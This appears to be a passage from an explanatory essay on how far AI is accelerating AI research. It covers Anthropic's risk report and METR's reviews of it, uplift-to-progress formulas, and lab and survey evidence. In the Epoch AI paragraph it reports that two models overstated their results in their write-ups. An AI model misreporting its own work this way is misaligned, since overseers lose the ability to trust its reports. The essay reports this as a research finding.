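Anthropic had itself rated the danger from automated research "low" in a risk report published in August. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), found the company noticeably less confident in that rating than before, because models were reaching the top of its best task-based tests.

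Anthropic reported publicly that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version of the report. According to Brinsa, the central estimate there was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also wrote that an overall speedup above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speedup factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

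METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low. It also finds that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR's main estimate has an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Yet "not yet by a factor of 2" puts Anthropic below a threshold in its policy. A sharp threshold for something this hard to measure leaves a lot of room for interpretation, and a company with a stock market listing ahead may prefer the interpretation that keeps it below the threshold.

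METR had found larger faults in Anthropic's previous report, from February. METR (2026) agreed with that report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but thought the evidence for it inadequate. The report relied partly on a small staff survey with coarse answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research long before it could do all of it.

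### Why doubling progress takes more than doubled labor

If AI made every researcher at a company twice as fast, its models wouldn't improve twice as fast. Greenblatt's post gives a simple model with two steps. Better algorithms come from researchers and from the computing power for their experiments:

algorithmic progress = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in experiment compute)^0.45

Here growth means growth beyond the usual trend. Algorithms in turn supply about two thirds of AI progress, while bigger training runs supply the remaining third:

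overall progress = ⅔ × algorithmic progress + ⅓

Doubling researcher uplift without adding computing power makes algorithmic progress about 1.46 times as fast (2^0.55) and overall progress only 1.3 times as fast, because researchers think of experiments faster but then have to wait for computers to run them.

The formula also gives the uplift that a doubling requires. Greenblatt is unsure of the weight on labor and considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table adds 0.5, the weight Cotra uses.

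| Weight on labor | Researcher uplift that doubles algorithmic progress | Researcher uplift that doubles overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6.25 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 |

Kwa uses this formula's figure of 3.5 as the uplift at which Anthropic would reach its threshold. But the threshold concerns overall capabilities, so by Greenblatt's numbers the uplift would have to be about 5.3.

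Cotra arrives at 4 to 9. She also starts from the fact that algorithms are only part of progress, and estimates that they would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. She widens this range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain, then squares both ends because labor and experiment compute count equally in her model.

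Greenblatt's 3.5 and Cotra's 4–9 appear to disagree mostly because they refer to different kinds of progress. Greenblatt's 3.5 is the figure for doubling algorithmic progress, while Cotra's range is for overall progress. Greenblatt's figure for overall progress is 5.3, well inside Cotra's range. Using a weight of 0.55 rather than 0.5 makes little difference.

In considering what happens next, Cotra accounts for good ideas getting harder to find, which Greenblatt sets aside. In the past, companies kept progress steady as the easy ideas ran out by hiring more researchers each year and using more computing power. If the pace of progress doubles, the easy ideas run out sooner, so labor has to grow faster to maintain the new pace. Hiring can't suddenly accelerate, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising. Cotra thinks it may need to be about 10 after months of faster progress.

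She notes that this is close to what Anthropic's staff say. In informal polls in October, they put their own speedup from the best internal model at about twelvefold on average. The agreement is weak support, because people voted with emoji reactions and METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. Greenblatt's formula can also run in the other direction, from an estimate of uplift to the pace of progress it implies:

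| Estimate for Anthropic | Researcher uplift | Implied pace of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's guess after the March survey | 1.55 | 1.2 |
| Kwa, second quarter of 2026 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Staff survey, March 2026 | 4 | 1.75 |
| Staff polls, October 2026 | 12 | 2.9 |

If AI accounts for 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, it has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Under this formula, that requires an uplift of a little under 4, which is well above Kwa's estimate for the spring and far below the October polls. Uplift may have risen between those dates, since models improved. But the formula does not account for ideas becoming harder to find, and the required uplift would be about 2.8 with a labor weight of 0.7 and about 11.5 with a weight of 0.3. Nobody has measured researcher uplift at Anthropic well enough to choose between these estimates.

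Anthropic's earlier estimate of how uplift translates into progress was much less worrying. When it introduced Mythos Preview in April, the company estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing, or about 40 using the survey's figure of 4. Greenblatt was very skeptical of this estimate, and public models at the time put the required uplift at around 5 to 8.

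Some economists expect computing power to be such a tight bottleneck that faster researchers would barely help. Davidson also uses METR's result to argue against this view. A doubling that came mostly from labor would rule it out, though the bottleneck could still appear at higher speeds. This argument depends on the claim that computing power for experiments didn't speed up as well, which Tadepalli disputes.

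### Does AI let researchers do anything new?

All of this treats AI as a way to do the same research sooner, but one researcher METR interviewed said it also changes what people attempt. They used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and with AI they try far more of them. These researchers could have run the extra experiments without AI, but they wouldn't have.

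METR found no sign that AI working without people could yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though staff described "signs of life". OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October its agents completed alone 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks in writing code that serves models to users.

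A person could have done any of these tasks in an afternoon, so an agent that finishes one has saved time. The rise in the success rate from 23% to 46% is hard to interpret because researchers choose which tasks to give agents. If they give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, the success rate understates the improvement. Saving time this way also costs money. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

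Google DeepMind reported a different experience in October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but the company saw no significant speedup in its AI progress. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

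This is a useful warning against inferring faster progress from AI-written code alone. It doesn't contradict METR's findings, since the two companies may use AI differently and they measure progress with different indexes. Google DeepMind's account has also shifted. In an interview that The News International reported at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said AI's help in building its own successors was a major factor in recent gains.

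Inventing a method is a better test of new ability than finishing a task that takes an afternoon. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-devised one they had never seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already seen the method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

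In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers were still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the original studies rejected both results. Two questions are a very small sample, but the pattern matches what Anthropic said of Mythos Preview in April, that the acceleration was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment".

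Neither study tested people and AI together, so they don't show whether a researcher working with AI could invent something that neither the researcher nor the AI would have found alone. They also show why faster execution can make work pile up elsewhere. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom for *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026). The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. For many of them, AI seems to have sped up generating hypotheses more than testing them.

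Mathematics has a much clearer case of a result that people hadn't reached. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026), and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

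Mathematicians without AI had failed to solve the problem for 80 years, so their completion curve had stayed flat at zero for longer than any trial could realistically run. The comparison group was everyone who had worked on the problem, with all the tools they had. Someone might still have found the disproof eventually, but the chance for any particular mathematician was close to zero. The result fits the definition of capability extension better than almost anything in the workplace trials, although it is also delegation because the model did the mathematics itself. One success doesn't give a success rate, since it leaves out the problems on which the model failed.

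Mathematicians could check the disproof by reading it, but AI researchers have to run experiments to learn whether a new training method works. Even if a model had equally original ideas about training, testing them would still require computing power.
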